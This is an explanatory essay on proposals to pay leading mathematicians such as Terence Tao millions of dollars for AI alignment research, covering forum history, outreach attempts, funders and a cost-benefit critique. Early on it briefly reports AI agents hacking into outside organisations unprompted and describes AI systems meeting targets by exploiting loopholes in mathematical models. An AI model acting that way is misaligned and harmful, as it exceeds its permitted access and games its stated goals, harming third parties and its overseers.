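# Proposals to pay world-leading mathematicians millions of dollars to work on AI alignment

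## What is being proposed, and why mathematicians?

Since at least 2021, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have suggested paying the world's best mathematicians to help prevent it. The usual version is an offer of $5 million or $10 million for a year of research on AI alignment, and the usual example of a recipient is Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The suggestion circulated on internet forums partly as a joke, but its supporters came to mean it seriously, reasoning that even a small chance of progress would be worth the price.

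### Alignment and its funders

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. A highly competent system can still do things that nobody wanted. For example, in the summer of 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had hacked into outside organisations without being explicitly told to, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*.

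Tao has described a less obvious form of the same failure. In an October 2026 talk at UCLA, covered by the Chinese technology site ITHome in *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*, he worried that people will hand AI systems problems in areas such as power grids, air traffic control or drug development without understanding the mathematical models involved. An AI system might then exploit a loophole in the model and meet the stated target without achieving what people wanted.

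The money for the proposed offers would come from AI-risk funders, the foundations and donors who pay for work meant to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. One of the best known is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. It gave the first $10 million to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit that opens its first research term in January 2027, according to Jackson's introduction to an interview with one of the institute's founders, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. Another is Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Its programme offers grants of up to $500,000 each and had already chosen more than two dozen researchers, according to Observer's *Eric Schmidt's $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety* (2025). Governments also fund this work. The British government's AI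 Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The proposed payments are far larger than usual. Five million dollars for one person is ten times the largest Schmidt grant, and the $10 million that some people have suggested for Tao alone would equal the budget of the whole Schmidt programme.

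### Colbourn's fellowship

The fullest version of the idea comes from Greg Colbourn, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) collects other people's earlier suggestions, and in it Colbourn tries to answer the objections. He worked on it from November 2021 to November 2022 and was about to publish it when FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had been one of the field's richest prospective donors, and Colbourn thought it inappropriate to talk about spending so much money in the aftermath. He published the text in March 2023 without updating it.

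Colbourn proposes paying about $5 million for a year of full-time work on alignment. Contracts could be as short as three months, and he sets no firm limit on pay, at one point mentioning $1 billion. The fellowship would be by invitation only. Fellows would be paid for their time and effort, so one who worked hard and found nothing would keep all the money. Colbourn sees this as a complement to prizes, which pay only for success, and suggests a funder could combine the two by offering $5 million for a year's work on a well-specified sub-problem and another $5 million for solving it.

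Before offering anyone the full year, he would invite candidates to a two-week retreat, with all expenses paid, in a pleasant place where they could bring their families. They would spend the first week on assigned readings and the second with leading alignment researchers, in seminars, brainstorming sessions and dinners. Only those who showed real interest by the end would receive a longer offer. The retreat is the cheapest part of the plan and perhaps the most informative, since it would show whether such people engage with the problem once they have looked at it.

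The longer stay would be a sabbatical, which the organisers would arrange with the fellow's university so that the fellow could return to the job afterwards. If the university objected, the funder could pay it as well. Colbourn's example is $10 million to Tao and $5 million to UCLA, a total of $15 million for one year of one mathematician's time.

Fellows could work from home, visit the main alignment organisations or use a shared house. Colbourn thinks it silly to supervise them like junior researchers, since the point is to hire people cleverer than those hiring them. Existing alignment researchers would act as sounding boards. He would not require publications, arguing that academic incentives favour small, safe results and that some findings could help other people build dangerous systems sooner. Fellows would instead discuss their work in confidence with a panel from the granting committee.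 This would avoid the problems with publishing, but almost nobody outside the panel could tell what the money had bought.

Colbourn acknowledges that the proposal could backfire. It could attract brilliant people who have no interest in the problem but see an easy way to get rich. It could also introduce them to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer, and some might prefer it. He calls this risk significant and says it could defeat the whole idea. As a partial remedy, he suggests asking each candidate for a rough research plan before the main fellowship and going ahead only if the plan addresses a central part of the problem.

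He also worried that if a lone cryptocurrency millionaire made the offer, academics might dismiss the millionaire as a crank and think less of alignment research as a result. He therefore wanted a prestigious university institute or a respected public figure to run the fellowship, but had found none willing by the time he published.

### Terence Tao, and the people his name stands for

Tao grew up in Adelaide, Australia. At 13 he became the youngest person ever to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he finished his doctorate at Princeton by the age of 20. In 2006 he received the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green proved that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced runs of any length, such as 3, 7, 11. He has also done applied work, helping to develop the mathematics of compressed sensing, a method for reconstructing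 an image or signal from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. About twenty years ago a colleague compared him to Mozart, which led to the nickname in the title of Prospect's October 2026 profile, *Meet the 'Mozart of maths'*. In the profile, Tao is unenthusiastic about the label. Bumiller writes in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that people typically describe him as one of the greatest living mathematicians.

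Because of this reputation, Tao's name became a convenient shorthand in the forum discussions. Some people meant Tao himself, citing his unusual range and his willingness to work on applied questions, while others used his name for any mathematician of comparable brilliance. A few thought he was the wrong example even on the proposal's own terms. One commenter preferred the German Fields medallist Peter Scholze, arguing that Scholze had made his career by bringing order to areas of mathematics that lacked a settled framework. Alignment also lacks one, and researchers call it pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they have not yet agreed on its basic questions and methods.

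Colbourn names Tao and Gennady Korotkevich, a champion competitive programmer, as candidates. He suggests the offer might go to any Fields medallist, or more broadly to Nobel laureates in physics, winners of the equivalent prizes in computer science, and possibly philosophers and economists. He also considers olympiad winners, the most highly paid engineers, and the best players of board and video games. His most general criterion, which doesn't depend on credentials, would extend the offer to anyone whom a panel of leading alignment researchers would want on their "dream team" and who would otherwise be unlikely to work on alignment.

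For him, the panel avoids the dispute over whether pure mathematics is the right background and spares funders from judging talent in a field they do not understand. But it also leaves all the judgement to researchers who disagree about what their field needs and might well choose people who think as they do.

Mathematicians remain the central case because, in Colbourn's view, one person's insight could make an enormous difference to alignment. He contrasts this with climate change, where a lone genius might discover a new source of energy but a great many people would still have to build it and put it into use. With alignment, he suggests, it could be enough for a small group to accept a proof and apply it to the first system to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people across most intellectual work. He adds that alignment may be impossible for systems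 far more capable than humans. A proof of that, or a refutation of a supposed proof, would be very valuable, and the question might appeal to a pure mathematician.

This picture is contestable, since a safety proof covers only the conditions its author has written down, and much of the difficulty lies in writing down what people want from a powerful AI system. But the narrower idea that mathematicians have something to offer has support within the profession. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agrees that mathematicians' training suits them to contribute. He sits on the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose co-founder Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety.

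### Three disputed premises

Colbourn's argument holds only if alignment is a hard and urgent problem, its greatest shortage is of people with rare ability, and money can attract them.

He calls alignment arguably the hardest and most important problem that humanity faces, and would treat a more than 10% chance of AGI arriving within ten years as reason enough for emergency measures. Many mathematicians have since come to share some of this alarm. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the risk. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, presents their letter. Tao wrote in a preface that he supported the letter but could not sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry. Yet he told Prospect that he is not overly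 anxious about AI as an existential threat and worries more about a major failure of the internet or the banking system in the next year or so. Gowers joined the institute's panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and he remains too uncertain to argue for any particular view.

Urgency also weakens the proposal in one respect, because research takes time. By March 2023 Colbourn thought it was too late for the fellowship to be the best response. His first priority was a worldwide halt to AGI development, though he still wanted someone to try the fellowship. Gowers reports that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term. The fellowship makes most sense to someone who expects dangerous systems soon enough to justify the expense but late enough for a year of thought to help.

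The claim about ability is that a handful of extraordinary people would add more than a larger number of good ones. Colbourn says that many programmes already recruit promising students and that the biggest gap is at the very top. He also quotes a blunt rejection of his idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI risk for more than two decades: "You cannot just pay $5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses". By "legible" Yudkowsky means that outsiders can recognise the talent from prizes or proved theorems. He doubts that such people, or their funders, could tell good alignment work from bad. Colbourn grants that Yudkowsky may be right and that excellence does not always transfer, noting that Michael Jordan never became a leading baseball player. He still thinks somebody should run the experiment.

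Recent progress in AI raises a doubt that Colbourn could hardly have considered in 2022. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models still struggled with arithmetic in 2023. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and Tsimerman told the newsletter he was confident that AI would very shortly surpass professional mathematicians at what they currently do. If he is right, the ability to prove hard theorems is becoming easy to obtain, and a fellowship would have to pay for something else, such as judgement about which theorems would help. A fair number of the other mathematicians the newsletter interviewed expected AI to complement human talent rather than replace it.

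Colbourn concedes that most of the mathematicians he has in mind are already comfortable and follow their curiosity, and that Tao has won millions of dollars in prizes. But he argues that they could spend the money on scholarships or institutes of their own, and that few of them have probably ever had a serious offer on this scale to do something different. If $5 million is too little, he would let them name their price. Tsimerman's move shows that an eminent mathematician can change course, but the two reasons Gowers gives for it are fear of what AI might do and a loss of faith in the future of the mathematics Tsimerman enjoyed, not pay.

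## Who has proposed it, and has anyone been asked?

For years before Colbourn suggested paying eminent mathematicians to work on alignment, forum users had discussed the idea. Many of them were pseudonymous, and few had the money to pay anyone. Some people with a budget or access to Tao also took an interest, but none of them reported in those discussions that they had made him an offer.

### The idea from 2014 to 2022

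An early version appeared in March 2014 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded. In *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, VipulNaik (2014) asked why organisations that complain of a shortage of talent do not pay more for it. One commenter, CronoDAS, asked whether there was any living person whom the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Yudkowsky works, would like to hire if money were no object, and wondered about Tao, at perhaps $10 million a year.

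Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's chief executive, replied that researchers need some real interest in a problem, or they will drift towards whatever suits their own tastes or careers. He thought Tao would be good if he became interested, but did not know whether he could. Muehlhauser knew of no star mathematician who wanted to work on the problem and was holding out for a high salary. He said he would ask MIRI's donors for the money if he found a suitable one. The nearest thing to a sign of interest he mentioned was a short social media comment by Gowers about a result by the researcher Paul Christiano, and he did not think it showed much. Twelve years later, Gowers explained in print why he had joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute.

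So Muehlhauser thinks money could remove an obstacle for someone who already wanted the job, but Colbourn's fellowship depends on the stronger claim that money could make someone want the job.

Another commenter, Adele_L, suggested Vladimir Voevodsky as someone who had already shown that he could change direction. After winning the Fields Medal in 2002, Voevodsky felt that he had run out of big ideas in his field and asked what he could most usefully do for mathematics with his skills. He spent two years trying to connect pure and applied mathematics and, by his own account, "totally failed". He then turned to software that checks proofs, which led him and others to a new foundation for mathematics. Nobody in the thread reported contacting him, and he died in 2017.

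The same discussion helps explain why no organisation was advertising superstar salaries. VipulNaik had listed five possible reasons: a shortage of cash, a real lack of suitable people, a belief that good people should accept low pay, the harm unequal pay does to morale, and an irrational dislike of high salaries among employers and donors. Yudkowsky, speaking from experience, ranked morale first, dislike of high salaries second and the lack of suitable people third. He wrote that merely advertising such a salary upsets colleagues and donors at once, while an organisation that never advertises one may never hear from the people who would want it. Muehlhauser agreed, admitting that he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries at MIRI and thought in retrospect that its board had twice been right to be bolder. He also worried that effective altruist donors preferred "martyr-ish" pay.

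Colbourn expects his proposed stand-alone fellowship programme to largely avoid the distortions that a huge pay gap causes within an organisation, because fellows would not work alongside colleagues on ordinary pay. But the programme would still need donors willing to fund it, and he never found any.

The familiar version of the proposal appeared in November 2021, in a comment on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the edited transcript of an online chat from that September. The commenter recalled that people used to joke about paying Terence Tao $10 million to work on alignment for a year, and asked whether anybody had considered actually doing it, or just asking him. The commenter thought the same probably applied to the top 100 mathematicians in the world, and claimed to be working on the "get 10 million dollars" part.

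On 11 November, D0TheMath (2021), in *D0TheMath's Quick takes*, reposted one of the replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its writer doubted that $10 million would do much to sway Tao. The writer instead proposed a standing invitation to every world-class mathematician, physicist and theoretical computer scientist to take a sabbatical on AI safety with no strings attached, and predicted that many academics in poorly funded theoretical fields would eagerly accept. Tomás B., whom Colbourn later quoted, wanted to make the outrageous offers and see what happened. He wrote that a civilisation that could identify its smartest people and would not offer them "NBA-level salaries" to work on alignment would be "really pathetic".

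Colbourn was making similar suggestions on both forums. When another commenter proposed turning the offer into a fellowship, Colbourn took up the idea. His working titles included "Megastar Salaries for AI Alignment work", and he later considered naming the programme after I. J. Good, one of the first people to draw attention to superintelligent AI. He also shared the plan in private chat groups and entered it in a competition for project ideas run by FTX's charitable fund.

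Others proposed different terms. One LessWrong commenter who knew MIRI's staff thought MIRI should offer Tao $10 million for only six months, but didn't know whether it already had or, if not, why. In June 2022 the user trevor relayed a scheme in which a funder would pay 100 leading mathematicians and machine-learning researchers $1 million each for a year's work and promise $100 million to anyone who solved alignment. Trevor reasoned that even if all 100 failed, many would keep working on the problem to win the prize, and would tell their friends about it or hire them to help.

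### Approaches to Tao, Kontsevich and Hassabis

The clearest public account of someone raising the subject with Tao comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. On the company's podcast, he imagined a "gray zone" shortly before AGI when it might be best to stop making systems more powerful, analyse them in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematical results about their limits. He thought all the world's greatest minds should be working on the problem by then. He had told Tao that it was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, and he spoke of assembling scientists like the Avengers, the comic-book superhero team. But he admitted, "I didn't quite tell him the full plan of that", a remark the LessWrong user P. noted.

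Hassabis described a conversation that involved no salary or starting date. His plan depends on somebody recognising the grey zone when it arrives. Colbourn feared there would be no clear enough warning and wanted the "Avengers" assembled as soon as possible, at least for a short retreat. P. was more worried that if DeepMind paused near the finish, laboratories that carried on would get there first, and so thought somebody had to start the theoretical work well beforehand.

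Around the start of March 2022, in a discussion that concluded *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao "if he showed up". He also wrote that advisers had always told him such offers were futile. P. inferred that Yudkowsky had never even emailed Tao.

P. decided to write to Terry Tao, and posted a draft on LessWrong in June 2022, in a post whose title begins *Has anyone actually tried to convince Terry Tao*. P. knew of nobody who had tried, and gave readers until 23 June to explain why P. should not send it to Tao's university address. In the draft, P. told Tao that Hassabis and Yudkowsky both wanted him to work on alignment. P. conceded that the problem might not be the most interesting one to him, but insisted that it was urgent and would deeply affect his family if Hassabis was anywhere near right that AGI was 10 to 20 years away. The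 draft ended with links to introductory reading.

The draft email offered no money. P. invited organisations to say on what terms they would hire Tao, so that the email could include them, but nobody in the discussion gave any. The email P. nearly sent was therefore an appeal to conscience from a stranger, and we can learn little from the reaction to it about how Tao would respond to an offer of $5 million from a reputable institution.

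Readers disliked the tone. TekhneMakre thought the draft ignored Tao's curiosity and the fact that he had no reason to trust P.'s judgement of what was important. Citing the wishes of prominent people in AI made it look as though P. expected Tao to take orders from them. TekhneMakre would have sent him the technical arguments researchers use among themselves, not material for beginners. A reader with a background in mathematics pointed out that cranks already pester Tao on his blog about how he should spend his time, and that he sensibly ignores them. Joseph Van Name said the sender needed to be a competent mathematician with a problem Tao would find interesting, and offered a problem of his own in random matrix theory, on which Tao has written a book.

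P. explained that the draft mentioned Hassabis because Tao might trust an AI researcher's judgement, and agreed to rewrite it. P. then learned that someone with a much better chance of success was about to contact Tao, and left it to them. When a later reader asked for news, nobody in the thread could say whether that person had contacted Tao or how Tao had answered.

P. then considered other people. A commenter, interstice, had proposed Maxim Kontsevich, another Fields medallist, because of his remarks on a 2014 panel with Tao and other eminent mathematicians. According to interstice, Kontsevich was the only panelist who thought AI might match human mathematicians within their lifetimes, and he added that working on it might be immoral. Someone who knew Kontsevich was considering approaching him, and P. asked for an introduction, but the thread does not record the outcome. Other commenters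 wanted to look for younger people who had done impressive technical work and were far less busy than Tao.

P. had also drafted an email to Hassabis, urging him to assemble his team at once. It got a better reception, although one reader pointed out that DeepMind had long had an alignment team. P. replied that an ordinary team was not enough. P. planned to send the email the following week and, if that did not work, to try to reach Hassabis through a DeepMind employee. The thread contains no answer from him either.

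A participant in another LessWrong discussion reported second-hand that people had offered a small number of leading researchers salaries of more than $500,000 a year. According to the participant, those in machine learning and computer science were used to such offers, and those who worked in universities often rejected them. The participant gave no names, so the report is hard to check. Even if it is accurate, the salaries may have been as little as a tenth of what Colbourn had in mind, and most of the researchers were not mathematicians.

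### The case against uncoordinated emails

P. saw almost no downside to sending an email. The worst realistic outcome P. could imagine was something like the letter Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, which warned about atomic weapons and helped start the American programme to build them. Even that seemed unlikely to change much, since Elon Musk had already tried to warn governments about AI.

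Adam Zerner answered that each appeal makes Tao less likely to respond well to the next, and that if word spreads, other mathematicians might lose patience before a funder has even written to them. He preferred to reach Tao through people Tao already listened to. He also suggested a $50,000 reward for anyone who got a response from Tao, or $50,000 to Tao himself for sitting down to discuss the problem. The second offer is a hundredth of the price of Colbourn's fellowship and would partly test the same idea, by showing whether money could at least buy a serious conversation. DirectedEvolution was more concerned about the precedent, because one person can ignore one email, but phone calls and uninvited office visits in the name of AI risk could become invasive.

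The November 2021 discussion had already raised a related problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors call the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects them all, and each decides alone, the step happens more often than it should, because only one person has to misjudge it. In their example, a sports team is planning a surprise party for its coach. Most players want to keep the secret, but a single player who thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach can spoil the surprise.

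Suppose that writing to Tao would do harm, that 20 people are considering it, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one of them writes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. To reduce that to 10%, each person's chance of error would have to be about 1 in 190. If the 20 instead voted and followed the majority, the chance of a mistaken email would be below one in a million, even with the 10% error rate. In practice their judgements would not be independent, since they read the same forums, and a vote would not protect against a mistake they all shared.

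The commenter who had suggested the $10 million offer doubted that the curse applied, because a secretary would probably delete the email, and if it did reach Tao he would be mildly annoyed and forget about it. The commenter thought dozens of emails might bias him a little against the cause, but he would stay open to argument. A critic replied that after dozens of emails Tao would reasonably conclude that people in an echo chamber were targeting him, and that the number of emails would grow with the number of people worried about AI, whether or not their case was good. Someone else expected people to be more open to a problem if they heard about it from more people, though perhaps not people like Tao.

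An email does no harm if a secretary deletes it, but it does no good either, so this defence works best for the messages least worth sending.

In another reply to Zerner, a commenter wrote that many people who care about alignment avoid taking the initiative because they assume somebody has already considered the idea and rejected it, which is often untrue in so small a field. The commenter advised preparing carefully and then actually doing it, and Zerner was grateful for the advice. P. replied to DirectedEvolution that coordination was part of the purpose of the post, which asked other people not to write to Tao without telling the group.

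P. also wanted a list of about 100 people of Tao's calibre, because one of them might agree even if Tao would not. Approaching many people helps for the same arithmetical reason that having many senders hurts. If each of 100 mathematicians had an independent 2% chance of accepting, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 87%. The chances are probably not independent here either, because mathematicians talk to one another and a clumsy first approach could make the others less likely to accept. A funder who took both points seriously would have one credible person make all the approaches, which is roughly what Colbourn was trying to arrange.

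### Colbourn's search for a backer, and the collapse of FTX

Colbourn was just as wary of clumsy approaches, and kept his own proposal fairly quiet while he looked for a prestigious sponsor. He wanted the opinion of Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who he thought might want to back something like it. He was also willing to contribute a significant fraction of his own net worth. In private messages, a few prominent people expressed some interest, but none would take it on.

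Colbourn added a note on 31 March 2023, the day after publication, saying he had exhausted many lines of private inquiry and found nobody with similar plans. A reader asked whether this included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, three of the main AI-risk funders, and why they would not at least run a pilot. Colbourn answered that people at those organisations knew of the idea, but none was keen enough to try even the two-week retreat. He guessed that this was partly due to a general aversion to downside risk, and added that people took a much narrower range of ideas seriously before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

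That explanation comes from Colbourn, not from the funders. But a two-week retreat would have cost a small fraction of one fellowship, so the expense is unlikely to have stopped them. Doubts about the idea, or about being associated with it, are a more likely reason.

Colbourn's Plan B was to raise the money first and then approach Tao. Supporters could pool about $10 million in a DAO, an online collective whose members contribute cryptocurrency and decide together how to spend it. If Tao replied with even a "maybe", prestigious institutions might join in. Colbourn preferred to find a few individuals who would commit the money, because scientists did not think highly of cryptocurrency.

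FTX's charitable fund had announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its view of AI, and Colbourn had wondered whether such amounts were becoming respectable. He last edited the main text on 4 November 2022. FTX collapsed within days, removing that donor. When a LessWrong reader asked whether approaching Tao was still feasible, another commenter, gjm, took the question to refer to FTX and the loss of the "big pile" of money around alignment.

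Yet the funders Colbourn had sounded out were already unwilling when money was plentiful. In the text he finished that November, he still described effective altruism as having a lot of money to deploy and looking for megaprojects. FTX's failure made a sponsor harder to find, but it does not explain why he didn't already have one. Money on this scale has since become available for mathematics and AI safety, such as Coefficient Giving's $10 million for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, though that went to an institution rather than to one famous person.

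In the comments under Colbourn's essay, someone with a master's in computer science from Oxford offered to work on alignment for a year for $250,000. Colbourn asked for evidence of ability and said that, with so little time left, he was not hopeful unless the applicant was a genius or already had new insights. In a later comment he called the fellowship the best AI safety idea of 2022 and said the best of 2024 was PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful systems. He thought the fellowship might now be much less necessary, because governments had become involved and their AI safety institutes were attracting top talent.

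### What Tao has said about AI

Forum users kept discussing Tao after Colbourn published. Before a June 2023 workshop on AI and mathematical reasoning, one LessWrong user wondered whether it might be a chance to interest him in alignment. Another user replied sceptically that the workshop was online and Tao would be busy moderating discussions. This user added that they had heard such suggestions several times a year, without any explanation of why Tao in particular was desirable, beyond his fame for being clever.

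By then Tao was discussing AI publicly, mostly as a tool for mathematicians. In 2024, when DeepMind reported that its systems had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, he called it "great work" that had again shifted expectations of what AI could do. LessWrong users disagreed about his views. One considered him very conservative because he discussed what AI could already do and did not extrapolate. Another thought he was optimistic about AI's progress, since he expected it to co-author mathematical papers soon, but noticed that he did not discuss the consequences outside mathematics.

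In 2026 Tao wrote more about those consequences, recalling on Mastodon that pedestrians and motor traffic could share the streets, with the benefits of both, only after thoughtful urban planning and new social and legal rules (Tao, 2026). Read as an analogy for AI, this is an argument for planning and regulation, of which technical research would be only a part. In March he also publicised a call for projects from the AI for Math fund, which is run by Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets and had a further $13 million available. His continuing interest in AI therefore does not depend on anyone paying him to study its dangers.

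He went further in September by supporting the Royal Society Fellows' letter on existential risk, though he also told Prospect that he was not overly anxious about that risk. These positions are compatible, since even an unlikely catastrophe can deserve attention. But they differ from the belief behind the proposed fellowship, which is that alignment is probably the most urgent problem in the world and worth interrupting a career for.

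Tao already knows that the problem exists. In 2022 P. was fairly sure that most people of Tao's calibre had either never heard of alignment or had dismissed it, and thought that getting them to consider it seriously might be the hard part. Anyone approaching Tao now would have to offer something else, such as a good problem, capable collaborators or the money itself. But Tao declined to sign the Royal Society letter because he had collaborated with the AI industry, and accepting $5 million or $10 million from an AI-risk funder could raise a similar question about his independence.

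A good problem may be easier to find. At UCLA in October, Tao described the danger of an AI system meeting its stated target by exploiting a flaw in a mathematical model. This is an alignment problem in terms an applied mathematician can work with. P. asked Tao in the draft to care about a problem, while admitting that he might not find it interesting. A funder could now start with a problem Tao raised himself.

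## Is the price small beside the stakes?

Nobody has yet had to raise the $10 million. The argument for spending it compares the cost of a year of one person's work with the death of everyone alive. Colbourn makes this argument only loosely. He concedes that the fellowship would cost a great deal per hour of thinking, and at 2,000 working hours a year his $5 million comes to $2,500 an hour. He replies that the stakes are as high as they can be and that the funder would be buying the best thinking available.

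Put more strictly, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI might kill all 8 billion people alive.
2. A year of a leading mathematician's work on alignment would lower the chance of that by some amount, however small.
3. A life is worth at least $1 million.
4. Spending is worthwhile if the loss, multiplied by the reduction in its probability, exceeds the cost.

On this argument, the funder should pay whenever the offer reduces the chance of extinction by more than its cost divided by the value of what could be lost. Eight billion lives at $1 million each come to $8 quadrillion, so the break-even probability for a $10 million offer is one in 800 million. That is the smallest absolute reduction in risk that would justify the price. If AI carries a 10% chance of extinction, the mathematician needs to remove one 80-millionth of that risk.

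A million dollars a life is a cautious figure. American policymakers use about $10 million, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones. At that value, the break-even probability for a $10 million payment falls to one in 8 billion. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. He also notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. So the idea of paying heavily to avoid a small chance of disaster has support beyond internet forums. But Jones is estimating what a whole society should pay for a substantial cut in risk, and his figures don't show whether spending a particular $10 million would cut the risk at all.

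### Why almost any spending passes

A bar of one in 800 million is so low that nearly any proposal clears it. Colbourn mentions pay of up to $1 billion, for which the break-even probability is one in 8 million. At $100 billion it is only one in 80,000. The same calculation would justify spending $10 million on a mathematician picked at random, a lobbying campaign or a prize, as long as someone could describe how the money might make the future slightly safer. A funder cannot pay for all of them, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one to another.

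The field's budget shows how low the break-even bar is. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of donors compiled in mid-2026, lists what each expects to give this year, roughly $1.8 billion in total. If every $10 million of that achieved only the break-even reduction, the year's giving would lower the chance of extinction by about one in 4.4 million. It is hard to imagine a donor being satisfied with that. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the $1.8 billion lowers the chance by a tenth of a percentage point. The average $10 million then lowers it by about one in 180,000, and $10 million spent on a mathematician who only broke even would achieve about 1/4,400 of that reduction.

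That comparison is a little harsh, because returns probably diminish. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model in which each further dollar spent on a risk lowers it by less. The next $10 million should therefore achieve less than the average $10 million before it. Even if it achieved only a tenth as much, the bar would be one in 1.8 million, still hundreds of times higher than break-even.

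High stakes also make mistakes worse. A fellow who drifted into capabilities research, as Colbourn fears some might, could raise the risk. If the chances of helping and harming are both one in 400 million and the effects are equally large, the expected benefit is zero. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small well enough to know which is larger, so a supporter who relies on the break-even figure cannot be sure the offer does more good than harm.

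### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for the discomfort that this kind of reasoning causes, and Bostrom later turned it into a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until it outweighs any doubt. Because Pascal always multiplies rewards by probabilities, he hands over the wallet.

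Someone asking for $10 million to hire Tao could use the same trick. They could say the funder should refuse only if the chance that a brilliant person will achieve anything is below one in 800 million. Nobody can be that sure about such things, so the funder would have to pay, and the next person to ask could make the same argument.

One reply from supporters is that the stakes in the calculation are finite. The mugger can promise any amount, whereas the figure of $8 quadrillion counts only people now alive. This reply fails for versions of the calculation that include all future generations. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives an illustration in which including them yields about 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar. Its author once accepted such conclusions, and now wonders whether they come from deference to authority, insensitivity to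 scale and a shortage of empirical evidence.

Another reply is that the danger is not far-fetched. Jones writes that many experts put the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade at 0.3% or more. That is true but only partly relevant, because the risk could be large and one fellow could still make no difference to it.

The best reply is that each alignment researcher's share of the credit may be tiny while the whole field's effect is considerable. One safety inspector rarely prevents a plane crash, but inspectors are worth employing because together they prevent many. I agree as far as that goes, but a supporter who accepts this argument can no longer rely on the break-even figure. An inspector is worth hiring because the average inspector does measurable good, and the corresponding number for alignment is something like one in 180,000.

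Nobody can measure how much a mathematician's work would reduce the risk from AI. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews the ways a donor could set a standard for this kind of work. It rates randomised trials as impossible, natural experiments as unlikely, and direct estimates of the reduction in risk as feasible "with effort". A funder therefore does better to compare the mathematician with other researchers who are trying to do the same job and whose effect on the risk is just as uncertain.

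### Forty researchers or one

The funder can make the comparison without putting a value on a human life. They can ask how many years of full-time work by an ordinary alignment researcher the same money would buy, and whether a year of the mathematician's work would be worth more than all of them.

The Oxford graduate who replied to Colbourn offered a year's work for $250,000. Anthropic pays members of its four-month AI Safety Fellows programme $3,850 a week, according to Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, a vendor's blog post for grant applicants. That comes to about $200,000 over a full year. At these rates, $10 million buys 40 to 50 researcher-years.

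Researchers also need computers, offices and insurance. Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month of computing on top of their stipend. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, suggests that employing someone costs an organisation about twice their gross salary. It estimates the full cost of each safety researcher at four AI companies at $300,000 to $600,000 a year.

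| Price of a researcher-year | Basis | $5 million buys | $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Anthropic fellow's stipend (Granted AI) | 25 | 50 |
| $250,000 | Offer made to Colbourn | 20 | 40 |
| $380,000 | Fellow's stipend and computing (Granted AI) | 13 | 26 |
| $600,000 | Full cost at the best-paying companies (*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*) | 8 | 17 |

Higher prices for an ordinary researcher's year favour the mathematician, who may need little beyond a desk. But even on the most favourable estimate, the mathematician's year has to be worth 17 ordinary ones to justify $10 million, or eight to justify $5 million.

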